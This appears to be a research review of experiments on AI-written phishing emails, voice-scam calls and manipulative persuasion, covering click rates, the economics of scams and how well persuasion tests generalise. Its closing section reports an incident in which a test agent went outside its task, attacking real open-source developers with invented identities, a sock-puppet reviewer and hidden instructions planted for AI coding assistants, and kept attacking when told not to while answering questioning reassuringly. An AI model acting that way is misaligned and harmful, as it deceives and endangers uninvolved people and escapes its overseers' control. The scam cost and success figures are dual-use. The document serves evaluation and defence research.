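*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., USENIX Security 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which researchers sent emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its compulsory phishing training. The administration and the staff council had approved the training, but employees did not give individual consent and could not opt out. A week before the first email, everyone received a warning that an exercise was coming, with advice to delete suspicious messages. The researchers also set the spam filter to let their emails through, so the click rates measure how employees reacted to the emails, not whether the filter would have blocked them.

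Given only an email address, small open models read the top search results, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and composed a personalised email. An attacker can run these models privately on one graphics card. For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote to 100 randomly chosen employees, spending five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing each email.

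| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for AI personalisation because they divide those clicks by emails sent. The table uses emails delivered throughout.)

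The researchers conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That is probably too high, because everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, whereas most of those who got a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have public information. Of the 547 whose emails arrived, 32 clicked, or 5.9%. Compared with this group, people who got personalised emails were about 1.8 times as likely to click, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.5.

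Unexpectedly, the employees with the most public information clicked least, at 6.3%, compared with 12.7% for those with little and 12.1% for those with a moderate amount. They clicked on generic emails almost as often as the others did (5.5% against 6.0%), which makes it less likely that they were just warier people. Czybik and colleagues found a more likely explanation in the emails. When given a long profile, the models paraphrased it and drifted off the subject, so the emails contained fewer personal details. A better model might not have this weakness, and then the people with the longest profiles could become the easiest to deceive.

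### Why the click rates disagree

AI-written spear phishing got clicks from 54% of people in one experiment and 10% in the other. The experiments differed in almost every respect, and most of the differences would make the first rate higher. Nobody has tested the differences one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

The volunteers had agreed to receive emails, while the employees had just read a warning about them. Czybik and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people who received no warning clicked more often. The volunteers had also described their work, which helped the AI find the right person and choose a relevant topic. Many of the volunteers were students, and both the experts' email and the published example of an AI email offered them research work with a deadline. The employees mostly got conference invitations, seminar announcements and administrative notices,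 which are easier to ignore.

The models differed too. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model at the time, while the German team used a 14-billion-parameter model to write its emails. In a small side trial with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models. The 10.4% is therefore closer to a minimum for a cautious attacker with modest equipment than to an estimate of what AI can do.

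AI matched the human experts in the American experiment but got fewer than half as many clicks per email as the human expert in the German one. These findings are compatible, because the American experts wrote a mass email and the German expert wrote 100 individual ones. A claim that AI is as good as a human at phishing therefore means little without knowing how long the human spent on each target.

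Even generic phishing has no standard click rate. Two training campaigns at TU Braunschweig in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, and a similar email used by Czybik and colleagues had a rate of 4.1%. They also cite an experiment by Weinz and others with 36,699 recipients, in which more than 30% of people clicked on generic AI-written emails, particularly in smaller companies. Click rates depend on the message, the recipients and the timing as much as on the model, so an evaluator could not apply the 54% rate to a bank's staff.

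Some researchers avoid deceiving anyone by asking people to judge emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people recruited online rated how suspicious emails seemed. On average, they rated real phishing emails 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless ones, and AI-written spear phishing emails 0.36 points *less* suspicious than harmless ones. This is good evidence that people can't rely on a phishing email looking suspicious. But the ratings don't show how many people would click, since people ignore many emails they don't suspect.

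### Phone calls

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest voice experiment, with 4,100 US adults surveyed. Each person heard a recording of one call or read a transcript, then rated the caller and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The 37 conditions covered five scams, six AI voice systems and human callers for comparison. Across the five scams, 16.5% of people answered "yes" or "unsure". The highest rate was 36.1%, for a cloned voice presented as the listener's sister in distress.

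Most of that 36.1% were unsure. Help Net Security's *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work* (2026) reports that only 6.5% said "yes" to the sister's cloned voice, which leaves nearly 30% who hesitated. Hesitation helps a scammer, who can keep talking, but the survey can't show how many of these people would eventually have paid, because nobody in it lost or risked any money.

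It isn't clear whether the survey overstates or understates the danger. People may say they would refuse a request, then give in when a relative seems to be crying on the phone. They may also agree to things in a survey that they would check if their own savings were at stake. The cloned voice belonged to a researcher whom none of the participants knew, so the experiment didn't test how people react to a copy of someone they know. The researchers also cut refusals, disclaimers and beeps from the recordings, which made some commercial systems sound more capable of running a scam than they are.

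Comparisons within the experiment are more reliable than the rates, because these distortions affect most conditions similarly. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' summary, reports that voices from Sesame and ElevenLabs did about as well as human callers in many of the tests. With the same five AI voices, the odds that a listener would or might comply were about three times as high for a donation request as for a fake call from Mastercard.

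Help Net Security concludes that the script persuades people and the voice hardly matters. The donation result supports the claim about the script. The main evidence for the claim about the voice is that each extra point of rated persuasiveness was associated with 2.58 times the odds of complying, while rated human-likeness had no separate effect. But the same listeners gave the ratings and said whether they would comply, and someone inclined to comply may rate the caller as more persuasive for that reason. A stronger test would keep the script fixed, randomly assign listeners to different voices, and measure what they do.

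Detection rates are also easy to misread. Participants correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time, but they recognised human voices as human only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the condition. They were calling most voices artificial, and a listener who called every voice artificial would identify 100% of AI callers without being able to tell them apart from people. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) also asked listeners whether voices in phone-scam recordings were human and how confident they were. Such answers are a poor guide to harm, because people in the larger survey were sometimes persuaded by callers they had recognised as AI.

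In an earlier experiment with live calls, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built an AI caller from GPT-4 Turbo, an ElevenLabs voice and ordinary telephone services (*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 2024). They recruited 240 people online to play employees who knew some of an invented company's secrets, and divided them into four groups. One group had no warning, and the other three had increasingly explicit warnings. Overall, 52% of participants revealed sensitive information. The rate was 77% with no warning and 33% with the strongest warning.

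The participants actually disclosed information, rather than saying that they might, but the secrets were fictional, and paid role-players may assume that their task is to have a conversation. The experiment also had no human callers, so it can't show whether AI was better or worse than a person. Its most useful finding is the fall from 77% to 33%. Any exaggeration from the role-play probably affected all four groups, so the warnings most likely caused much of the difference.

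Researchers can test phishing with real calls if there is enough ethical oversight. Before AI callers existed, *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* tested telephone phishing at a university and varied the area code that recipients saw, to learn whether calls that seemed to come from Washington succeeded more often than those from local or toll-free numbers. None of the AI voice experiments covered here both made real, unexpected calls and compared the AI with a human caller.

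### From compliance to loss

A click is an early stage of the theft. The victim may still have to enter a password or open a file, the attacker may have to get past a second login check, and someone has to turn the access into money. In the German experiment, a click led to a page explaining that the email was part of a training exercise, so the experiment didn't measure these later stages. Heiding and colleagues list the later stages of an email attack as future work.

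How much the click rate matters also depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker needs just one employee of a company to click, and recipients act independently. With 20 recipients, the German rates give

personalised: 1 − (1 − 0.104)²⁰ ≈ 89%

generic: 1 − (1 − 0.059)²⁰ ≈ 70%

With 100 recipients, the chance of getting at least one click exceeds 99% with or without AI. An attacker who can write to the whole staff will therefore almost certainly get a click without AI, and what happens afterwards depends on the company's other defences. In a consumer scam, by contrast, each new victim brings in more money, so an 80% rise in clicks could mean an 80% rise in income.

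Information about losses comes from victims. LBC's *Educating people about life-like AI can help prevent 'devastating' scams* quotes a figure from the banking body UK Finance that victims of deepfake scam calls lose an average of £595, and some more than £13,000. That average covers only people who lost money and reported it. Banks don't see the calls that failed, so nobody can use the average to work out the loss per call. Experimenters know how many attempts they made, but they don't see any losses.

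### The profit calculation

Researchers who want to know whether AI makes phishing profitable have to fill this gap with assumptions. For email, AI is much cheaper than a human writer. Czybik and colleagues spent about three cents per personalised AI-written email, or 29 cents per click. Their human writer took seven minutes per email, which at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour would cost about $4 per email and $17 per click. The human's emails were more than twice as likely to get a click, but each click would still cost more than 50 times as much.

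Profit is harder to estimate because it depends on the share of clicks that lead to money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for phishing, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate online marketing: 0.6% for real estate, 7.9% for food and drink, and a median of 2.35%. They assumed that each success brings in $136, that each AI email costs five cents and takes a minute of someone's time, and that this person could otherwise earn the average US wage. The middle column below gives the estimated hourly profit after deducting that wage. The last column repeats the calculation with the click rate from the German university.

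| Share of clicks that lead to money | Profit per hour at 53.8% clicks | Profit per hour at 10.4% clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$11 | −$32 |
| 2.35% | $66 | −$18 |
| 7.9% | $310 | $29 |

At the median conversion rate, replacing one experiment's click rate with the other's turns a good income into a loss. The minute of human time matters just as much. If the system runs unattended, the attacker saves that minute's wage and every entry in the table becomes a profit, though the smallest is only about 3.5 cents per email. Heiding and colleagues note that they left out the time needed to turn a click into money, so their profit estimates are probably too high.

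For voice phishing, the researchers estimated that building the system takes 260 hours at $62 an hour, or $16,120. They calculated that a caller with an ElevenLabs voice would have to work continuously for 226 days to recover this. The implied profit is

$16,120 ÷ (226 days × 24 hours) ≈ $2.97 per hour

Gemini and Sesame had break-even times of 282 and 655 days, which imply profits of about $2.38 and $1.03 an hour. The other three systems lost money.

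These break-even times assume one call at a time. Software can make many calls at once, and with 100 lines the 226 days fall to a little over two. The estimated development cost may also be too high. The Financial Times' *Voice phishing is AI fraud in real time* explains that callers once had to link separate tools for recognising speech, composing replies and producing a voice, but newer speech models let them create a working system in minutes. Whether an hour of calling makes a profit matters most, because a scammer can multiply even a small profit by adding lines.

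The comparison with human scammers depends on wages. The researchers estimated that a human caller paid the US wage of $34.55 an hour loses $27 an hour, which means the caller brings in about $7.50 an hour before wages. A caller who brought in the same amount but was paid $2 an hour would make the gang about $5.50 an hour, more than the best AI system. Heiding has made the same point in an online comment, though he expects this to change in the coming years. Help Net Security points out that large scam operations in Southeast Asia already pay far less than American wages, and suggests that AI's main effect is to remove limits of language, staffing and location. That seems right, but the experiment didn't test it, since every participant was in the United States.

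A small illustration shows how fragile the $2.97 is. Figueiredo and colleagues estimated a cost of $0.50 per successful call when 77% succeeded and $1.16 when 33% did, and both figures imply about $0.38 per call. Suppose an AI system makes 12 calls an hour and each theft brings in $136. Then

profit per hour = 12 × (136 × *r* − *c*)

where *r* is the share of calls that end in a theft and *c* is the cost per call. At $0.38 per call, *r* has to be about 0.46% to give a profit of roughly $3. The table halves and doubles each value.

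| Share of calls that end in a theft | $0.19 per call | $0.38 per call | $0.76 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | $1.47 | −$0.81 | −$5.37 |
| 0.46% | $5.23 | $2.95 | −$1.61 |
| 0.92% | $12.73 | $10.45 | $5.89 |

The profit disappears if the success rate halves or the cost of a call doubles, and it more than triples if the success rate doubles. Both inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A forum post called *The Economics of Replacing Call Center Workers With AIs* argues that voice AI was not much cheaper than human staff in 2025, and describes a start-up that could barely charge clinics more than its own costs. But if a theft brought in anything like UK Finance's £595, the calls would be profitable at a much lower success rate.

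A bigger survey would not solve this problem. At $0.38 per call, the system breaks even when 0.28% of calls end in a theft. Suppose researchers could make 4,100 real scam calls, which they cannot, and 19 ended in a theft. The rate would be 0.46%, with a 95% interval from about 0.28% to 0.72%. The low end is roughly the break-even rate, so even this experiment would barely distinguish a profitable scam from one that only covers its costs.

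### How late the measurements came

Researchers showed that language models could write spear phishing emails cheaply well before anyone measured how effective the emails were. In 2023, Julian Hazell used models to write tailored emails to more than 600 British members of parliament, at a few cents each, but did not send them. Heiding and colleagues tested AI-written emails on 101 people in late 2024. The journal version of their study, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues), came out in February 2026. The experiment on thousands of people was also published that year, about three years after the first demonstration.

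Figueiredo and colleagues published a small test of phishing by phone within a year of GPT-4 Turbo's release. The survey of 4,100 people followed almost two years later. By then, real-time speech models had made the older, piecemeal design unnecessary.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were old when the journal published the email experiment, and the German team deliberately chose models weaker than the best available. A developer deciding whether to release a new model therefore has no human click rate for it and has to extrapolate from its predecessors. Models can improve a lot between generations. In an earlier experiment by Heiding and others, with 112 participants, emails by GPT-4 got clicks from up to 44% of people, and emails by human experts got clicks from up to 79%. A year or so later, AI emails did as well as those by experts, although the comparison is rough because the messages differed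 and the groups were small.

Old test results can still apply to current attacks. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (September 2026) reported that the security firm Group-IB had found a phishing kit with a fully automated caller. The caller poses as a bank employee named Carolina, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and an ElevenLabs voice. The kit closely resembles the system that Figueiredo and colleagues had tested two years earlier, so their experiment gave defenders useful warning of the method, though not of how much money it would make.

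### Which quantities researchers have measured well

The cost of making an attack is the best-measured quantity. Two teams with different models and methods put it at three and four cents per personalised email, and anyone can update the figure from current prices. Both experiments found that personalised emails get more clicks than generic ones, so we can be confident of that too. We can also be confident that warnings reduce disclosure. The German experiment measured the click rate fairly precisely for one university's staff and a particular set of emails.

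Estimates of how AI compares with a skilled person are much weaker, because they depend on how much time the person gets and because the human groups were small. The published experiments on phone calls measured role-play or stated intentions, which can't be converted into a rate for unexpected calls. The share of clicks or agreements that lead to a loss is still a guess taken from marketing.

Phishing therefore supports the worry about measurement more than the worry about identification. Researchers had a familiar attack, willing institutions and an outcome that a computer can count, and they still could not establish whether an AI-run phone scam makes money. Banks and telephone companies might supply the missing number if they matched confirmed thefts to the calls or messages from the same campaign, including the ones that failed. Better models of victims would not supply it.

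## Whether results carry over between kinds of manipulation

If one test of persuasiveness showed how well a model would do at every kind of deception, evaluators wouldn't have to identify each attack type before testing for it. A high score would indicate a risk even from scams that nobody had thought of.

A general test could be useful even if success rates differed between kinds of manipulation. Suppose three models persuade 20%, 30% and 40% of people to change an investment, but only 5%, 6% and 7% to change a medicine. An evaluator who had tested only investments would overestimate the danger in medicine, but would still know which model was the most dangerous. A general test would fail completely only if the ranking also changed, so that a model that was poor at one kind of manipulation was good at another.

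### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared experiments on public policy, finance and health. They ran each experiment in the UK, the US and India, with 10,101 participants in total. The persuader was always Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind uses this method to test its models against its critical capability level for manipulation.

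The researchers define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. They consider an attempt to manipulate harmful even if it fails, so they measured how often the model tried ("propensity") separately from how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour ("efficacy").

Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and then joined one of three groups at random:

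- **Explicit steering.** The participant chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The researchers had given the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent information.
- **Flip cards.** The participant read one-sided arguments on cards, without any AI.

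Participants then gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it. One action was free, and the other cost them part of a small bonus. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or donate to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser or stake a bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements, and could consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

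The table uses odds ratios to compare explicit steering with the flip cards. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. A ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high with the AI as with the cards, and 1 means no difference. An asterisk marks results that chance is unlikely to explain.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
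| Opinion strengthened | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| Opinion reversed | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| Took the free action | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Took the costly action | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |

The model had by far the largest effect on opinions about investments and the smallest on opinions about supplements. With non-explicit steering, it strengthened people's opinions about supplements less often than the cards did (0.73). Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results on one of the three subjects are not highly predictive of results on the others. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, states more strongly that success in one domain does not predict success in another.

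The frequency of manipulation attempts did not predict success either. An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's responses when the model was explicitly steered and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the odds ratios for reversing an opinion on policy were similar, at 2.10 and 1.83. Some tactics may have been counterproductive. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The judge was also only 57% accurate on borderline cases, compared with 95% on clear ones.

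How often a model tries to manipulate people also depends on its developer's safety training. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request. Like other refusal tests, this test measures a model's safeguards and not how convincing it is.

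### What one model can show

In Google DeepMind's large, carefully designed experiments, the model's advantage over flip cards varied by subject. The experiments included only one model, so they can't show whether a ranking of models carries over from one subject to another.

Even that result depends heavily on the cards. The next table shows the share of people whose opinion strengthened, among those who were neutral at the start or already leaned toward the view that the AI or the cards supported.

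| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| AI with explicit steering | 56% | 49% | 59% |

On this measure the AI did worst in finance. Its odds ratio was high in finance because the finance cards persuaded hardly anyone, and low in health because the health cards worked about as well as the AI. The ranking for opinion reversals changed less. The AI still did best in finance (65%), but health (55%) moved ahead of public policy (about 49%).

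Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' views. They also suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health may have made it less engaging. Participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. If safeguards explain the model's weak result on health, someone who removed them might get a much stronger result.

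There is also a hint in the data, contrary to the headline finding, that rankings might carry over. If we treat the two sets of instructions as two persuaders, explicit steering did at least as well as non-explicit steering on all four outcomes in all three subjects. This is weak evidence, because most of the differences were small enough to be chance and the same people supplied several of the outcomes.

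The results also differed between at least two of the three countries for every outcome in every subject. In the health and policy experiments, people in India were more likely to take both the free and the costly action, although their opinions strengthened less often. A success rate from Britain therefore can't simply be applied to India. These comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they don't show whether the AI's advantage was larger in one country than another.

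We can therefore be confident that evaluators shouldn't apply a success rate from one topic to another. We don't know whether the most manipulative model in finance would also be the most manipulative in health.

### From opinions to actions

A scammer needs the victim to do something, such as send money, but most research on AI persuasion measures opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address and submitted the form. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared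 with a chat about a neutral topic.

The researchers found almost no relationship between how many opinions each version of the AI changed and how many signatures it got. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

Those correlations are less informative than they look. With only 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation of about −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight points the range is wider. The eight strategies also got similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation for opinions to predict.

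Stronger evidence comes from giving people many facts about the issue, a strategy the researchers tested in both experiments. In the first, it changed opinions almost three times as much as other prompts did but got no more signatures. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. An evaluator who used opinion change to identify the most dangerous strategy would have picked the wrong one.

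The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, but it got extra signatures mostly from people who already did. Many scams are probably more like getting signatures than changing opinions. Someone who replies to an investment offer may already want to invest, in which case the scammer only has to get them to act.

AI can influence purchases too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people chose a sponsored book after an AI tried to persuade them, versus 22% in a comparison group. AI persuasion clearly works on many subjects, so the disagreement is about how well a result on one subject predicts the size of the effect on another.

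### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence for a general persuasive ability comes from contests between AI and people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the persuaders tried to convince. In the first three, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and those people rated their agreement before and after. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

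| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but chance could explain the debaters' improvement.

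The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under the researchers' limits, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

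The amount of information probably explains this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

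However, the restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade by giving information, a strategy that works much less well under a length limit. An AI using a different strategy might have been affected less.

In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 human canvassers asked participants to donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

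The AI's advantage over people carried over from opinions to donations and held on all ten policy issues. This is compatible with the petition experiments, where the correlation was close to zero, because those experiments compared fairly similar versions of AI. The gap between AI and human persuaders is large enough to persist when the task changes. A general test may therefore be able to detect a big jump in ability but not to rank two leading models.

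The researchers also adapted the AI to the new task. For donations, they used only Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in the earlier experiments. They told it to explain what a donation would achieve, because earlier research had found that such information leads people to act. An evaluator testing a model on a new kind of deception would have to find the right strategy again, and might underestimate the model if they reused the old strategy.

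### Why fraud is different

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation for about £12 an hour, and the policy discussions typically lasted 14 minutes. A scammer, by contrast, first has to get a stranger to reply, and the stranger can leave at any time. Participants could also lose at most £1, which the researchers had just given them, and people probably guard their savings more carefully.

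Other differences favour the scammer. A persuader who argues for a policy or a real charity has to make a case for it, but a scammer can invent an emergency, pose as the victim's bank and tell the victim to keep it secret. A test of argument doesn't measure how well a model keeps up a false identity. An experiment on open persuasion could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the same model would commit fraud.

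The effects also last for different lengths of time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters a great deal to a political campaign with an election months away, but much less to a thief, who needs the victim to be convinced only until the payment goes through.

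The AI's advantage in speed may not help with fraud either. On the phone, a scammer can speak only as fast as the victim can listen. In a romance scam, a partner who instantly sends 300 words full of facts would seem odd. AI would still make each conversation cheaper without making it more convincing.

The romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues is the best available test of a longer deception. The researchers made their AI write like a person by having it send short, informal messages of 10 to 30 words, wait before answering, make small typing mistakes and go offline at night. Similar limits eliminated the AI's advantage in the policy debates, but in this experiment the AI still gained more trust and compliance than the human partners did.

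Participants' comments suggest why. They described the AI as a good listener that was always positive and interested in them. They also sent it most of their messages. The largest difference was in emotional trust, while the difference in perceived reliability could have been due to chance. If attention and warmth win trust over a week, counting a model's factual claims would not measure what makes it good at this scam.

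The experiment shows that AI can keep up such a deception for a week, but it doesn't precisely measure AI's advantage over people. Of the 22 participants, 10 complied with the AI's final request and 4 with the human partner's. The request was to install a harmless app, and the AI and the human partners recommended different apps, so some participants may have preferred one of the apps. The human partners came from a university, had six hours of training, and lacked the experience of real scammers. The researchers also told participants to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment didn't test whether the AI could have held their attention without that instruction.

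Even within a single scam, one skill may not predict another. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that low-level workers gain a victim's trust, then hand the victim over to senior specialists, who take the money. The gangs evidently think the last stage needs different people. A model that does well in a week of friendly conversation may still be unable to talk someone into a large payment or calm a victim who is trying to withdraw their savings.

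### A general measure, separate tests or both

Some researchers hope to derive a general measure of persuasion from theory. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) points out that results vary widely even when people persuade people. Advertising, for example, may sway inexperienced customers but not experienced ones. The paper proposes using Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics in which one party chooses what information to reveal and the other, who may fully understand the first party's motives, updates their beliefs rationally. Researchers can then measure persuasion on different subjects using a common scale. But a fraud victim misunderstands the other party's motives, so a score from such a test would leave out much of what makes fraud work.

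Evaluators therefore need both a general test of persuasion and separate tests for the kinds of manipulation that could do the most harm. The general test is easy to repeat on each new model, and a sudden rise in the score would be a good reason to look more closely. A low or unchanged score would not be reassuring, because the model might still be good at winning trust or impersonating a bank. The separate tests need to measure what people do, in the countries where people will use the model.

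Evaluators may not need a separate test for every type of attack. A fake investment adviser and a fake romantic partner tell different stories, but both have to win trust over several weeks before they ask for money. Evaluators could learn about both scams from one test of that ability. A fake call from a bank has to work within minutes, so it would need a different test. Grouping attacks by what the attacker has to achieve would greatly reduce the number of tests, although someone would still have to think of each group.

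Researchers could find out how far a general measure works by testing many models on the same set of subjects. Suppose the true correlation between models' scores on two subjects is 0.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about

((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.867)² + 3 ≈ 14 models

where 0.867 is a standard transformation of 0.7. With 1,100 people for each model and subject, about the size of Google DeepMind's groups, that would take roughly 31,000 participants. This is too many for most research teams, but developers could share the work. King reports that Google DeepMind has published all the materials needed to run its experiments, so other companies could add results for their own models as they release them.

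## Whether unlisted attack types can be found early

An attack type missing from a test plan can be found when a model does something unexpected in a test, when a company catches criminals using its service in a new way, or when researchers deliberately search for new attacks. The discovery is early only if it leaves enough time to build a test or a defence before the attack becomes common.

### An unplanned attack during a cyber test

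In July 2026, AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs using seven models. The agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through a service that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff read the agent's activity and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program and was trying to get its maintainer to accept it. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

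The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its research. It then invented identities, emailed the developers, and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who vouched for the code. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them.

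Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, recognised the code as malicious and warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir did not realise he was arguing with AI, and that the two accounts' replies made him doubt his conclusion until he ran the code in isolation. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

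When staff reviewed the other runs, they found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122. Nine Mythos 5 runs produced 17 of them, and one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other two. Many of the 19 were steps in the same line of activity, so they were not 19 separate attacks.

The test's scoring played no part in the discovery. A cyber range measures how far an agent gets through the challenge, so an agent that failed after a day of deceiving strangers could score the same as one that gave up. General security monitoring can reveal behaviour that nobody has listed, because staff look for anything unusual. The discovery also took some luck. The agent used the disguising service to get around a website's restrictions, and without those restrictions it might not have set off the alarm.

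### How much the set-up explains

The incident is weak evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had not told them to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But in other runs, agents went outside the rules even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

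Some outsiders thought the result was predictable. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, saying that an AI system had done the hacking people asked it to do. AISI, however, had not anticipated behaviour this extensive and severe. If Willison and Mitchell are right, evaluators could have identified the risk in advance by asking what a determined agent might do with the access they were giving it.

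AISI could not at first tell whether the agent believed its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation. They edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

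Yet when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the attack, it often answered that the attack was outside the rules and would harm a real person. Question sets are therefore a poor way to find this kind of behaviour, because an evaluator who only asked about such an attack would often have been reassured.

### A known attack by an unfamiliar attacker

The methods were familiar. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, uses the established term "spear-phishing" for the agent's emails. The earlier grid of 200 combinations doesn't include this attack, because its lists contain neither a volunteer who offers to fix a program nor a request to approve a code change. Adding that story and that request would cover it and bring the total to 5 × 9 × 6 = 270.

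The attacker was less familiar, because threat models for social engineering usually begin with a criminal who uses a model to deceive someone. In AISI's incident, nobody had asked for deception, and the agent turned to it to finish its task. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy had mentioned this possibility 15 months earlier, so it was not wholly unlisted, but now evaluators had seen it happen.

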